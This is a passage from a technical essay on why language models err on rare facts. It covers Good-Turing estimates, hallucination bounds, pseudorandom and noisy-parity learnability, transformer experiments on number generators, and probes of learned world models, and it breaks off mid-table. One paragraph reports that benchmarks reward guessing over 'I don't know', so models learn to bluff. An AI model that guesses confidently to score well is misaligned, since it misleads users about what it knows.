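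A single rule of this kind barely changes a model's average loss, but 100 million of them would together affect a tenth of all tokens and add 0.5 bits per token to the loss of a model that had learned none of them. So it is useful to know how much probability belongs to things that have not yet appeared in the data.

### Estimating the probability of the unseen

Suppose a harbor log lists 20 arrivals: a ferry eight times, a trawler five times, a tanker three times, and four other ships once each. Raw frequencies give a zero chance that the next arrival will be a ship not yet in the log. A method due to Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this chance by dividing the number of ships seen exactly once by the number of arrivals, which gives 4/20, or 20%.

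To see why this works, remove one of the 20 entries at random and check whether the other 19 mention the same ship. They fail to do so only if the removed ship appears once, which has a chance of 4/20. If arrivals are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the removed entry is statistically just like a new arrival after 19 others. With pᵢ for the frequency of ship i, the exact relationship is

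E[ships seen once / N] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1) = E[unseen probability after N − 1 arrivals]

The estimate requires no assumption about how many ships exist. It is rough for 20 arrivals, but its error shrinks approximately as 1/√N for any distribution. It gives only the total probability of new ships and doesn't indicate which ships they will be.

### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the Good–Turing estimate to derive a lower limit on how often a language model produces falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday and where. They assume that training documents are drawn independently, that each is true and contains at most one such fact, and that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. Their simplest result also assumes that, given the training data,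 all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally likely to appear in text.

The last premise is that the model is calibrated. If statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, the total probability the model gives each group should match how often statements in that group occur in real text. Miscalibration is the size of the mismatch.

Suppose that 20% of the training statements appear exactly once, so that about 20% of new statements from the same source will be ones the model has not seen. A model that only repeated its training statements would give them all of its probability, although they make up only 80% of new text. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated. A calibrated model has to give roughly 20% of its probability to unseen statements. It can't tell which of those are true, and nearly all of them are false, so it produces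 falsehoods about 20% of the time. Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

rate of falsehoods ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents.

The bound doesn't apply to every kind of error. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that follow from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger, or about facts that appear many times in the training data, which they think include the titles of most published articles. They suggest that when a model invents a reference, the cause may be something else, such as too little capacity to store all the titles.

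### Questions and the option not to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They compare producing a valid answer with the easier task of recognizing one. A test for the easier task consists half of valid statements, drawn as they occur in real text, and half of errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if it accepts exactly those statements to which it gives a probability above 1/E, with E for the number of possible errors. They prove that

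rate of errors ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

If the model accepts a fraction f of the E possible errors, each has a probability above 1/E, so their combined probability is at least f. If it rejects valid statements that make up a fraction r of real text, calibration requires it to give statements below the threshold a total probability of r, to within δ. At most V of those statements are valid, each with probability at most 1/E, so they account for at most V/E of that total and the rest belongs to errors. The model's total probability of producing an error is therefore at least f + r − V/E − δ, where f + r is twice the share of the test the model gets wrong.

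For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this leads back to the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose 20% of the training examples concern a person whose birthday appears only once. With a billion examples, the theorem implies an error rate of at least about 19%, minus any miscalibration. With a million examples, its correction terms lower that minimum to under 8%. These error rates apply to questions as they arise in the source, where famous people come up often. The model may be right about the birthdays it saw once, because they only indicate how many others it never saw. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the bound, so the bound cannot be raised much.

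One argument for assuming calibration is that ordinary training produces it. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the log loss, so the model had not reached the minimum. This argument covers base models, which are trained only on next-token prediction. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" does not make up answers, but it predicts text poorly. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward, which fits the idea that later training reduces calibration in pursuit of other goals.

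Later training doesn't always remove the errors, and the same paper attributes this partly to how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by giving that answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation and reports that the problem persists in the most advanced models.

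### Objections to the bounds

The bounds are hard to test on real models because the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which is usually unknown. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns, examined experimentally how falsehoods, facts seen once and miscalibration are related, and found that the numerical coefficients varied widely with model type, model size and data. The paper therefore relies only on the general pattern.

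Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that if unseen statements are equally likely to be true but some may be much more frequent than others, Kalai and Vempala's bound contains an error term that grows with the number of documents. For a large enough corpus, the bound falls below zero, so it can't rule out the possibility that more data would eliminate falsehoods. Das and Srivastava avoid this problem by replacing calibration with "innovation", the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. All of the training statements are true, so only a model that innovates can state a falsehood. They prove that such a model will, with high probability, state falsehoods at a rate tied to its rate of innovation, however large the corpus.

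They conclude that more data alone can't eliminate falsehoods once a model generates statements that aren't in its training data. But more data can reduce how much the model needs to do this. If the corpus comes to include nearly every fact, a calibrated model can give nearly all of its probability to statements in the corpus.

The premise that unseen statements are equally likely to be true is more restrictive than it may seem. Das and Srivastava point out that this framework counts anything the source can produce as a "fact" and has no other notion of truth. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly state sums it has never seen, and one that has learned a town's ferry timetable can correctly give next Tuesday's departure time. Both can produce new statements without error because the training data contain evidence about which unseen statements are true. The bounds apply only to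 whatever remains arbitrary after the model has learned all the patterns it can.

### Power laws and the long tail

How fast the unseen remainder shrinks depends on how frequencies are distributed. Suppose the r-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/rᵃ, with a above 1. N examples reveal most of the facts with frequencies above about 1/N, which are roughly the N^(1/a) most common ones. Adding up the frequencies of the rest gives

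unseen probability ∝ N^(−(1 − 1/a))

If a is 2, a hundred times as much data cuts the unseen probability to a tenth. If a is 1.1, halving that probability takes about 2,000 times as much data.

Kalai and Vempala note that in data of this kind, a constant fraction of the distinct entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset. Their bound instead uses the number of facts seen once divided by the number of examples. When a is 2, about half of the distinct facts appear once at any large sample size, but they make up a shrinking share of the examples, so the bound falls slowly as the data grow.

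The same arithmetic may explain scaling laws, the finding that a language model's average loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters or the computation used in training. Machine-learning researchers discussed an argument in 2026 that the power law comes more from the data than from the networks. Text contains patterns at every level of rarity. Each rare pattern contributes little to prediction, but there are so many more rare patterns that each level contributes about as much as the one before. If a network needs a roughly fixed number of examples to learn each pattern, more data lets it learn rarer patterns, and the remaining loss follows the formula for unseen facts.

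This argument requires each rare pattern to contain something new to learn, not just occur at a different frequency. A collection of coins with biases of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on produces outcomes at many levels of rarity, but a learner needs to find only a few numbers to predict them as well as possible. The argument also leaves open whether networks learn patterns one at a time, using a fixed amount of resources for each, and other mechanisms can produce power laws. If the argument is right, loss should fall smoothly while a model still lacks most of the rarest patterns.

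### Rare sentences in trained models

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check how well models estimate the probabilities of rare ones. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. They trained new networks on a million sentences from this language and compared the networks' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 more.

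The new networks gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Any imperfect model will underestimate to some extent, because the average shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence. Rarer sentences also tend to be longer, so small errors add up over more positions. The difference between training sentences and new ones is more revealing. After about five passes through the training data, the network estimated the training sentences almost perfectly, including the rarest, but still underestimated new ones.

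When LeBrun and colleagues trained networks on 30 million fresh sentences, the error fell at first but then leveled off for most of the range. One of these networks had the same design and size as the source, so in principle it could represent the artificial language almost exactly. This suggests that the training procedure, rather than a lack of capacity, caused the plateau.

Since probabilities always sum to 1, the missing probability had to go to other strings. When the researchers randomly swapped, deleted, inserted and replaced up to 30 tokens in the test sentences, the network gave the badly damaged versions too much probability. The networks had spread their probability too evenly over possible strings, including nonsense, rather than shifting it to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language is probably less structured than English, though they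 also found that less predictable languages were easier to learn.

The networks in that study had fewer than a billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, but much larger models still get rare facts wrong. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Large models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday. This is evidence that the tail remains difficult, but it concerns answers to questions rather than the probabilities of sentences, so it doesn't show whether the plateau would persist at current scale.

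### Rules that cover unseen cases

A model can learn someone's birthday only if it appears in the data, but other rare facts follow from a more general rule. A model that learns the rule may get those facts right even if they are missing from the data. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues studied this in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2025), using an artificial language with a grammar and restrictions on which words go together (a man can walk, but a telephone can't). The language had 900 nouns and 18,000 properties in ten classes, and each noun appeared with only a random 15% of the properties in its class. A small Transformer learned to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build them from given words.

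The model wrote grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps but was poor at the other tasks. At around 1,000 steps, just as its grammar first reached its best level, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects can go together. Its combinations went from almost all wrong to almost all correct. Its scores on unscrambling and on building sentences jumped soon afterward. A prediction based on its slow earlier progress on those two tasks would have missed the jump.

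Learning which descriptions fit which nouns took much longer. The model's score stayed low until about 10,000 steps, then climbed steadily to 30–35%. The researchers calculated that memorizing the pairs it had seen could have given it at most 20%, so it must have inferred some pairs it had never seen. The loss fell only slightly at the start of this climb.

Lubana and colleagues explain the climb with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join into a large network. In their account, each sentence that combines a noun with a property links the two. At first the links form many small clusters. Once there are about √(nouns × properties) links, a single large cluster begins to form. For a class with 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, that is only about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. A learner that treats everything in a cluster as belonging to one class can then infer most of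 the remaining pairs.

The theory predicts that the climb should start later in proportion to the square root of the number of properties, and it did when the researchers varied that number. The improvement in unscrambling sentences with descriptions was delayed much more, in proportion to that number raised to the power 1.5, which the theory doesn't explain. The agreement supports percolation as an explanation of when the data contain enough links, but it is weaker evidence that the network tracks clusters internally.

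Other pairs provide evidence about any given pair, so counting how often each pair occurs would overstate the data needed. This does not apply to a birthday that rarely appears in the data, because one person's birthday is not evidence about another's.

### An exception after 906 million cases

Frequencies can also be misleading about a sequence that contains no randomness. In 1919, the mathematician George Pólya studied whether whole numbers have an even or odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3 and has three, while 1 has none, which counts as even. Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 onward, the numbers from 1 to n include at least as many odd cases as even ones. For n from 2 to 10, the even count minus the odd count is 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails for some n, and Minoru Tanaka showed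 in 1980 that it first fails at n = 906,150,257.

Suppose a source prints 1 for each n at which the even cases are ahead and 0 otherwise, starting at n = 2. The first hundred million terms are all 0. A learner that uses raw frequencies then assigns zero probability to a 1, so its log loss becomes infinite when one occurs. A learner that uses the more cautious estimate (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r now counts the 1s among the first n terms, puts the chance that the next term is 1 at about one in a hundred million, and the chance of at least one 1 in the next 900 million terms at about 90%.

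But it would still be wrong about how the exceptions occur. Most terms from 906,150,257 to 906,488,079 are 1, which makes exceptions among the first billion terms thousands of times more common than the 3/N limit from the first hundred million allows. The limit fails because it assumes independent samples, and these terms are far from independent.

A program of a few lines generates the whole sequence by factoring each number and keeping track of the lead. A learner that had found this program could compute the exception without having seen one, and an ordinary computer could run the program that far in minutes. However, a hundred million zeros contain no evidence of prime factors. "Always print 0" is a shorter program that fits them equally well, so even Solomonoff's learner would favor it until the first 1 appeared. Goodman's "grue" has a similar structure, but it depends on a date that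 Goodman picked, while the exception at 906,150,257 is determined by arithmetic.

Now suppose the source instead prints whether each number has an even or odd number of prime factors. The two kinds are about equally common, so guessing from frequencies alone is right about half the time. The prime-factor rule predicts every term, which gives it an advantage of roughly a hundred million bits across the archive. A learner that looks only at the history of the lead in this archive would again find that the even cases have never been ahead after n = 1, while a learner that finds the rule can work out from the same archive that they will be ahead at n = 906,150,257. However, having so many terms doesn't make the rule easy to find.

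## Regularities that no feasible learner can find

A learner that tries counting prime factors can check that rule against the archive in minutes. Some other sequences follow equally short rules and contain more than enough evidence to identify them, but no known method would find those rules within the age of the universe.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose one turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. There are at most 2¹²⁸ possible streams, so a predictor with unlimited computing power can start with all the seeds and discard those that disagree with the bits so far. Each new bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After about 128 bits, the predictor knows the seed and can predict the rest of the stream. Its total log loss is at most about 128 bits, or 0.000128 bits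 per symbol. A computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If the generator is secure, there is no practical shortcut, and every feasible predictor's loss stays at about 1 bit per symbol to the end of the stream.

More data doesn't help. If the archive is one long stream from a single seed, the generator with that seed written in is a short, fast program that predicts it perfectly. Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor would soon favor this program, but training has no practical way to find it. If each document comes from a fresh seed, even a model that contains the generator's complete code can't predict a new document, because it would have to work out the new seed from the opening bits.

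### What security rests on

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the usual definition of a secure generator. Let D be a test, meaning a program that reads a string and returns 0 or 1. The generator is secure if, for every test that runs in polynomial time, the difference

|P(D = 1 on the generator's output) − P(D = 1 on fair coin tosses)|

shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the seed length k grows. "Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, which is the standard mathematical substitute for "feasible".

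Anyone who could predict the next bit noticeably better than chance would have such a test, since they could count their correct guesses. Andrew Yao proved the converse in 1982. Suppose a test returns 1 more often on n bits from the generator than on n coin tosses, by a margin of α. Replacing the coin tosses with the generator's bits, one at a time from the left, raises the test's rate of 1s by α in total, so at least one of the n replacements raises it by α/n or more. To guess that bit, a predictor keeps the generator's earlier bits, fills in the rest with coin tosses, and runs the test. If the test returns 1, the predictor guesses the value it tossed for that bit, and otherwise it guesses the opposite. It is right with probability at least 1/2 + α/n. So if no fast program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, the output passes every fast test.

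Secure generators exist only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no fast program can reverse it on more than a negligible share of random inputs. Nobody has proved that any exist, and a proof would also settle the open problem of whether P differs from NP. The evidence for them is that cryptographers have tried for decades to break the leading candidates and failed. The definition of a secure generator also describes only what happens as seeds get longer. For a particular generator with a 128-bit seed, "secure" means in practice that nobody knows an attack much faster than trying seeds one by one.

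### Hidden parities

Ordinary hidden Markov models can also be infeasible to learn. Suppose each document consists of 1,000 fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, followed by one more bit. A secret set of positions, the same in every document, determines that final bit. The bit is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, except in a random 10% of documents, where it is reversed. Computer scientists call finding the set "learning parity with noise".

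The observed law determines the secret set, so the set is identifiable. It takes 1,000 bits to specify, and each final bit provides at most 0.53 bits of information about it, so around 1,900 documents are enough in principle. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, and a guess that is correct except for one missing position makes predictions that are right exactly half the time, like those of a completely wrong guess. A learner therefore can't improve its guess step by step. Without the noise, each document would be a linear equation, and a learner could use ordinary algebra to find the set from slightly more than 1,000 documents. The best known methods for noisy data have running times that grow almost exponentially with the number of positions.

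A hidden Markov model with about 2,000 states can produce these documents. Its state records the current position and whether the secret positions so far contain an odd or even number of 1s. Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch used this connection in 2005 to show that a fast method for learning every hidden Markov model would also solve noisy parity, which most researchers believe is infeasible. Their result concerns the worst cases rather than typical ones, because they also gave a fast method for models in which, roughly, no state's probabilities are close to a weighted combination of the other states'.

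Anyone who knows the secret set can quickly predict the final bit, so the only hard part is finding the set. With fresh seeds, however, prediction is hard even for someone who knows the whole generating program.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Some web pages print the hash of a passage before the passage itself, and predicting the passage from its hash is also infeasible. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this example in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023), along with lists that give the product of two prime numbers before the primes. He argued that because such text is harder to predict than to write, training on human text doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it.

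Suppose a predictor's uncertainty about the passage is 300 bits and the hash is 256 bits long. If the passage comes first, a model that can run the hash function has a loss of 300 bits on the passage and none on the hash. If the hash comes first, a predictor with unlimited computation still has a total loss of 300 bits, about 256 on the hash and 44 on the passage. A feasible predictor loses 256 bits on the hash, which looks random, and the full 300 on the passage, because it can't use the hash to predict it. Its total loss is therefore 556 bits, 256 more than when the passage comes first. The example requires an unpredictable passage. If the page listed common passwords, a model could hash likely candidates and look for a match.

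Finzi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for one-way functions that match inputs one-to-one with outputs of the same length. Feasible predictors have a higher total loss when the output comes before the input, and the gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, where n is the input length. This guaranteed gap is much smaller than the 256-bit gap above, which assumes an ideal hash function.

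They also tested the effect with "rule 30", which updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbors. Researchers believe the rule is hard to run backward. A transformer that saw the starting row and predicted the row eight steps later reached the lowest possible loss. When it had to predict the starting row from the later one, its loss stayed above the minimum.

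Yudkowsky also concluded that models face a harder task than being human. Critics accepted the hash example but objected to this comparison. Predicting human text perfectly is harder than writing it, but no model predicts perfectly, and reaching the loss that models do reach might be easier than doing what people do. The hash example shows that a predictor could gain from being more capable than the people who wrote the text. It is weak evidence that training will produce such a predictor, since no feasible training could produce one that reverses a secure hash function.

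### Passing every bounded test

A model's next-token probabilities determine its probabilities for whole documents and vice versa, but computing one from the other may be infeasible. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, show this with documents that state a number and then its two prime factors. A program can sample these documents exactly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a next-token model has to factor the number. If no fast program can factor such numbers more than 1% of the time, then for long enough numbers the total variation distance between any fast model and the true distribution is at least 0.99, where 1 is the maximum.

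Their main theorem is a positive result about next-token training for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a running memory. A test takes an opening from a real document and a continuation of k tokens, either real or generated by the model, and returns 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over all positions in the document. For any tolerance ε and any limits on the size and running time of the tests, minimizing next-token loss at a suitable network size leaves no test within those limits with an advantage above ε. The required network size grows with k, 1/ε and the size of the tests, but not with the length of the documents.

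Like Yao's argument, this one turns a successful test into a better predictor. Suppose the documents list correct sums, but 20% of the model's sums are wrong. A test that checks the arithmetic and returns 1 for a wrong sum has a success rate, α, of 0.2. Multiplying the model's probability for every wrong sum by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, and rescaling reduces the share of wrong sums from 20% to 17%. Each correct sum becomes about 4% more probable, which lowers the log loss by 0.05 bits per sum.

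In general, a correction like this lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token, where α is now the test's advantage. A slightly larger network can include the test and apply the correction itself. If the best network of the next larger size improves the loss by less than ε²/(4k), then no test within the limits can have an advantage above ε, because including it would have lowered the loss by more than that. This rules out such tests without anyone having to know what they are. The loss can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of size increases can produce an improvement that large. If the starting size is chosen at random from a long enough list, comparing it with the next size is therefore enough to rule out these tests with a probability of at least 90%.

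The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each size, which for the noisy-parity documents could mean solving noisy parity. It also uses the true average loss and doesn't give the number of documents needed to estimate it. The corrected network may have to go through every possible continuation of k tokens, so its running time can be exponential. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound on running time exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps, even if the unspecified constant in its exponent is only 1. The theorem is compatible with the factoring result because it allows the model enough time to find the factors by brute force. The model has to get them right, since a quick test can check them by multiplying.

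A model that passes every feasible test can still be very far from the distribution of the data. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator might produce documents of a million bits, each from a fresh 128-bit seed. A model that has learned nothing about the generator and tosses a fair coin for every bit passes all feasible tests, by the definition of security. But the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible documents, so the KL divergence is at least 999,872 bits per document.

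Rare failures barely change the advantage, just as they barely change the average loss. If a model merely guesses the final bit of the noisy-parity documents, even a test with the secret set built in has an advantage of only about 0.0004. No test of sequences can determine whether the sealed box holds one fair coin or two.

### Transformers on pseudorandom numbers

Many widely used generators are not designed to be secure. The simplest is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the one before:

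next = (a × current + c) mod m

Here "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on unseen values of a and c. When m was fixed, a two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy for values of m up to 2³², given enough of the sequence.

The researchers worked out much of the method a small model had learned, which relies on repetition in the numbers' final binary digits. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8, for example, the sequence is 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1 and then repeats. Its numbers alternate between even and odd, and their last two binary digits repeat every four steps. The model copied the repeating final digits from the number that came earlier by the largest power of two the context allowed, and it used other earlier numbers to predict the remaining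 digits. Its accuracy therefore jumped at positions that are powers of two.

Algebra needs far less data. The first two steps in the example are +3 and −1, and 5 is the only multiplier that turns 3 into −1 when m is 8, since 5 × 3 is 15, one less than a multiple of 8. If m is a known power of two and the generator runs through all m numbers before repeating, three numbers always determine a and c. The transformers needed a number of terms that grew roughly as the fourth root of m. They had learned to predict the sequence perfectly, but with a much less efficient method than solving for a and c.

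In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) used harder generators that hide the current number and output a scrambled, shortened version of it. Transformers also learned these for m from 2¹⁴ to 2²², reaching 90% accuracy after about √m/2 outputs (128 for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²²). With a simpler generator that revealed only one bit of each 16-bit number, accuracy still reached 95% by the 256th output.

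At m = 2²⁰, however, training from scratch stalled. After 75,000 steps, accuracy at the 640th output was only 4%. Training worked when the researchers started from a model that had already learned a smaller m, and mixing in a few sequences from the smaller generator improved it further. The network was therefore large enough to hold a solution, but training from scratch had not found one in 75,000 steps. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, a theoretical paper from 2025, proves that a transformer can simulate a linear congruential generator and the more complicated Mersenne Twister, but this does not mean that training on their output would produce such a transformer.

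The default generator in the software library NumPy is a scrambled generator with m = 2¹²⁸. If the square-root pattern held at that size, a transformer would need about nine billion billion outputs. But a specialized attack published in 2020 can recover the hidden number from 64 outputs, given the multiplier and the scrambling method. It takes at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. So another feasible method may be able to find a pattern that next-token training can't. Tao and Barkeshli leave secure generators for future work.

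### A simple rule that training missed

A network can also fail to learn a rule that is easy to compute. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (AAAI 2026), Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues trained small language models on numbers from zero to two million, written in English words. Each model saw numbers sampled from a known distribution. The models learned several distributions well, including one in which all numbers were equally likely and one in which larger numbers were steadily more likely.

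In two other tests, the probabilities rose and fell in a wave as the numbers increased. When the wave repeated every ten numbers, the model learned it, because the end of a number's name shows where it falls in the wave. The estimated KL divergence fell from 0.43 to 0.007. When the wave repeated every three numbers, the probability depended on the remainder after division by three, and the model gave all numbers roughly equal probability. The estimated divergence rose slightly during training, from 0.69 to 0.73. The contrast between the two tests is clear, although the estimates use squared differences in log probability, which are reliable only when the two distributions are close.

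The missed pattern was common and important. Knowing either wave would save more than 0.4 bits per number compared with treating all numbers as equally likely. A program can also compute the pattern easily by adding up the values of the number words, ignoring "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and taking the remainder after division by three. As with the secret parity, leaving out one relevant word can make the partial sum almost useless, which may explain why training made no progress. But each number has only a few words, so nothing suggests that the search is infeasible. The experiment used one network design with about 6.3 million parameters, and a larger network or a different training method might succeed.

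### Information for a limited observer

Ordinary entropy assigns the million-bit stream at most 128 bits of information, but this doesn't indicate how unpredictable the stream will be to a feasible learner. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the observer's computing power. They use minimum description length, which selects the program that minimizes the combined length of the program and the data encoded with it, but they consider only programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T.

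The data's time-bounded entropy is the average log loss of the chosen program, and it measures the part of the data that looks random to the observer. The data's "epiplexity" is the program's length, and it measures how much structure the observer can extract. Finzi and colleagues prove that for n bits from a secure generator with a fresh seed, the time-bounded entropy is close to n and the epiplexity is close to a small constant, as they are for coin tosses.

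Nobody can search all programs, so in practice researchers train a neural network and roughly estimate epiplexity as the area between its loss curve during training and its final loss. The network has absorbed a lot of structure if the loss declines substantially over a long period, and little if it drops at once or never drops.

In one experiment, networks were given a row of 64 cells and trained to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the loss quickly fell to its minimum. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and apparent disorder, it kept falling slowly. Under rule 30, it barely moved. The researchers interpret the rule 30 result as nearly pure randomness for an observer with limited computing power. But a program of a few lines can compute the answer exactly with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, in a fraction of a millisecond.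 The estimated randomness therefore depends on what these networks could learn to compute, and an observer with limited computing power that could run this program would find no randomness in the same data.

A predictor with limited computing time may also benefit from learning structure that nobody wrote into the generating program. Conway's Game of Life updates a grid of cells by a few simple rules, which give rise to gliders, patterns that move steadily across the grid. A predictor with enough time can apply the rules step by step, but one that has to forecast a distant future quickly may do better by learning how gliders move and collide, which takes a longer program than the rules. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a model can learn more than the generating process contains. This is correct if "more" means a longer program, but everything true about gliders follows from the rules, and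 a model could forecast gliders well without having learned those rules.

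## Models trained on processes that are fully known

When researchers simulate planets' orbits, they know the law that generated the data because they wrote it. They can therefore check whether a network trained only on the planets' positions has recovered the law or just the shapes of the orbits. Astronomers could predict planets' positions accurately from the shapes alone after Johannes Kepler found, in the early 17th century, that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applied to tides and falling apples.

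### Orbits without a force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

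The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They used the planets of our solar system and supplied the correct force at 1% of the points. The network's predictions for the remaining points were poor.

A larger test covered 10,000 simulated systems and only the strength of the force. To find out what rule the network's answers followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Newton's formula is

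F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of the network's answers, and none was close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 × m₁. For comparison, the researchers used a simple method that was told the true masses, positions and velocities and copied its answers from the most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's formula every time.

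The search found five different formulas for the same network, which suggests that no short formula describes the network's answers. The search could use sines, cosines and exponentials, and it returns some formula for any set of numbers, so the strange formulas are not good evidence of laws that the network had learned.

The comparison also favors the simple method, which received each planet's mass directly. The network didn't, and it had little way to infer the mass from the orbit, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. But that can't explain the whole failure. In the solar system test, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the masses canceled out. In the larger test, they gave the network the correct force at two points in each new system, which is enough to work out the product of the masses.

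### Routes that end at the same corner

In "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024), Vafa, Justin Chen, Jon Kleinberg and others trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models almost always generated turns that the street map allows.

If two routes to the same destination have reached the same intersection, the same continuations are possible after both. The study used this to define two measures, both of which apply the idea behind causal states. Compression measures how often a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that have reached the same intersection. Distinction measures how well a model separates routes that have reached different intersections, by accepting after one route continuations that are impossible after the other.

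The models did poorly on both measures, although their turns were nearly perfect. The map that researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that do not exist, some of which passed over others. The models also often failed to reach the destination after a forced detour. Models trained on random walks through the city did better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because random walks include many more wrong turns and recoveries.

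These measures are much stricter than log loss. A model that occasionally accepts an impossible turn has a nearly perfect log loss but can score badly on them. The study is therefore good evidence that the models' maps were inconsistent, but not that the models had no map at all.

### The inductive bias probe

The 2025 study examined how a model learns new tasks instead of what it generates. The method, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, has five steps:

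1. Choose a hypothesis about the hidden structure, in the form of a rule that assigns a state to every sequence. In a board game, the state is the position on the board after the moves so far.
2. Make up a small task that depends only on the state. A coin toss gives each state the label 0 or 1, and 100 sequences receive the labels of their states.
3. Train a copy of the model further on these 100 examples, then record its answers for other sequences.
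4. Repeat this with new random labels until there are 100 retrained copies.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of sequences across all the copies.

If the model has a bias toward the hypothesized states, two sequences in the same state should receive the same answer from nearly every copy. Two sequences in different states should often receive different answers. The two scores are based on

R = P(same answer | same state)

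D = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

and the researchers rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a model that answers 0 to everything has a perfect R and the worst possible D.

They applied the probe to two kinds of data. The first comes from a lattice task, in which a walker moves among five positions in a row and each token is "left", "right" or "stay". The second consists of move sequences from Othello, a game in which players place tiles on a board of 64 squares. They tested five kinds of network trained on such sequences, along with untrained versions.

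| Network | Lattice: R | Lattice: D | Othello: R | Othello: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

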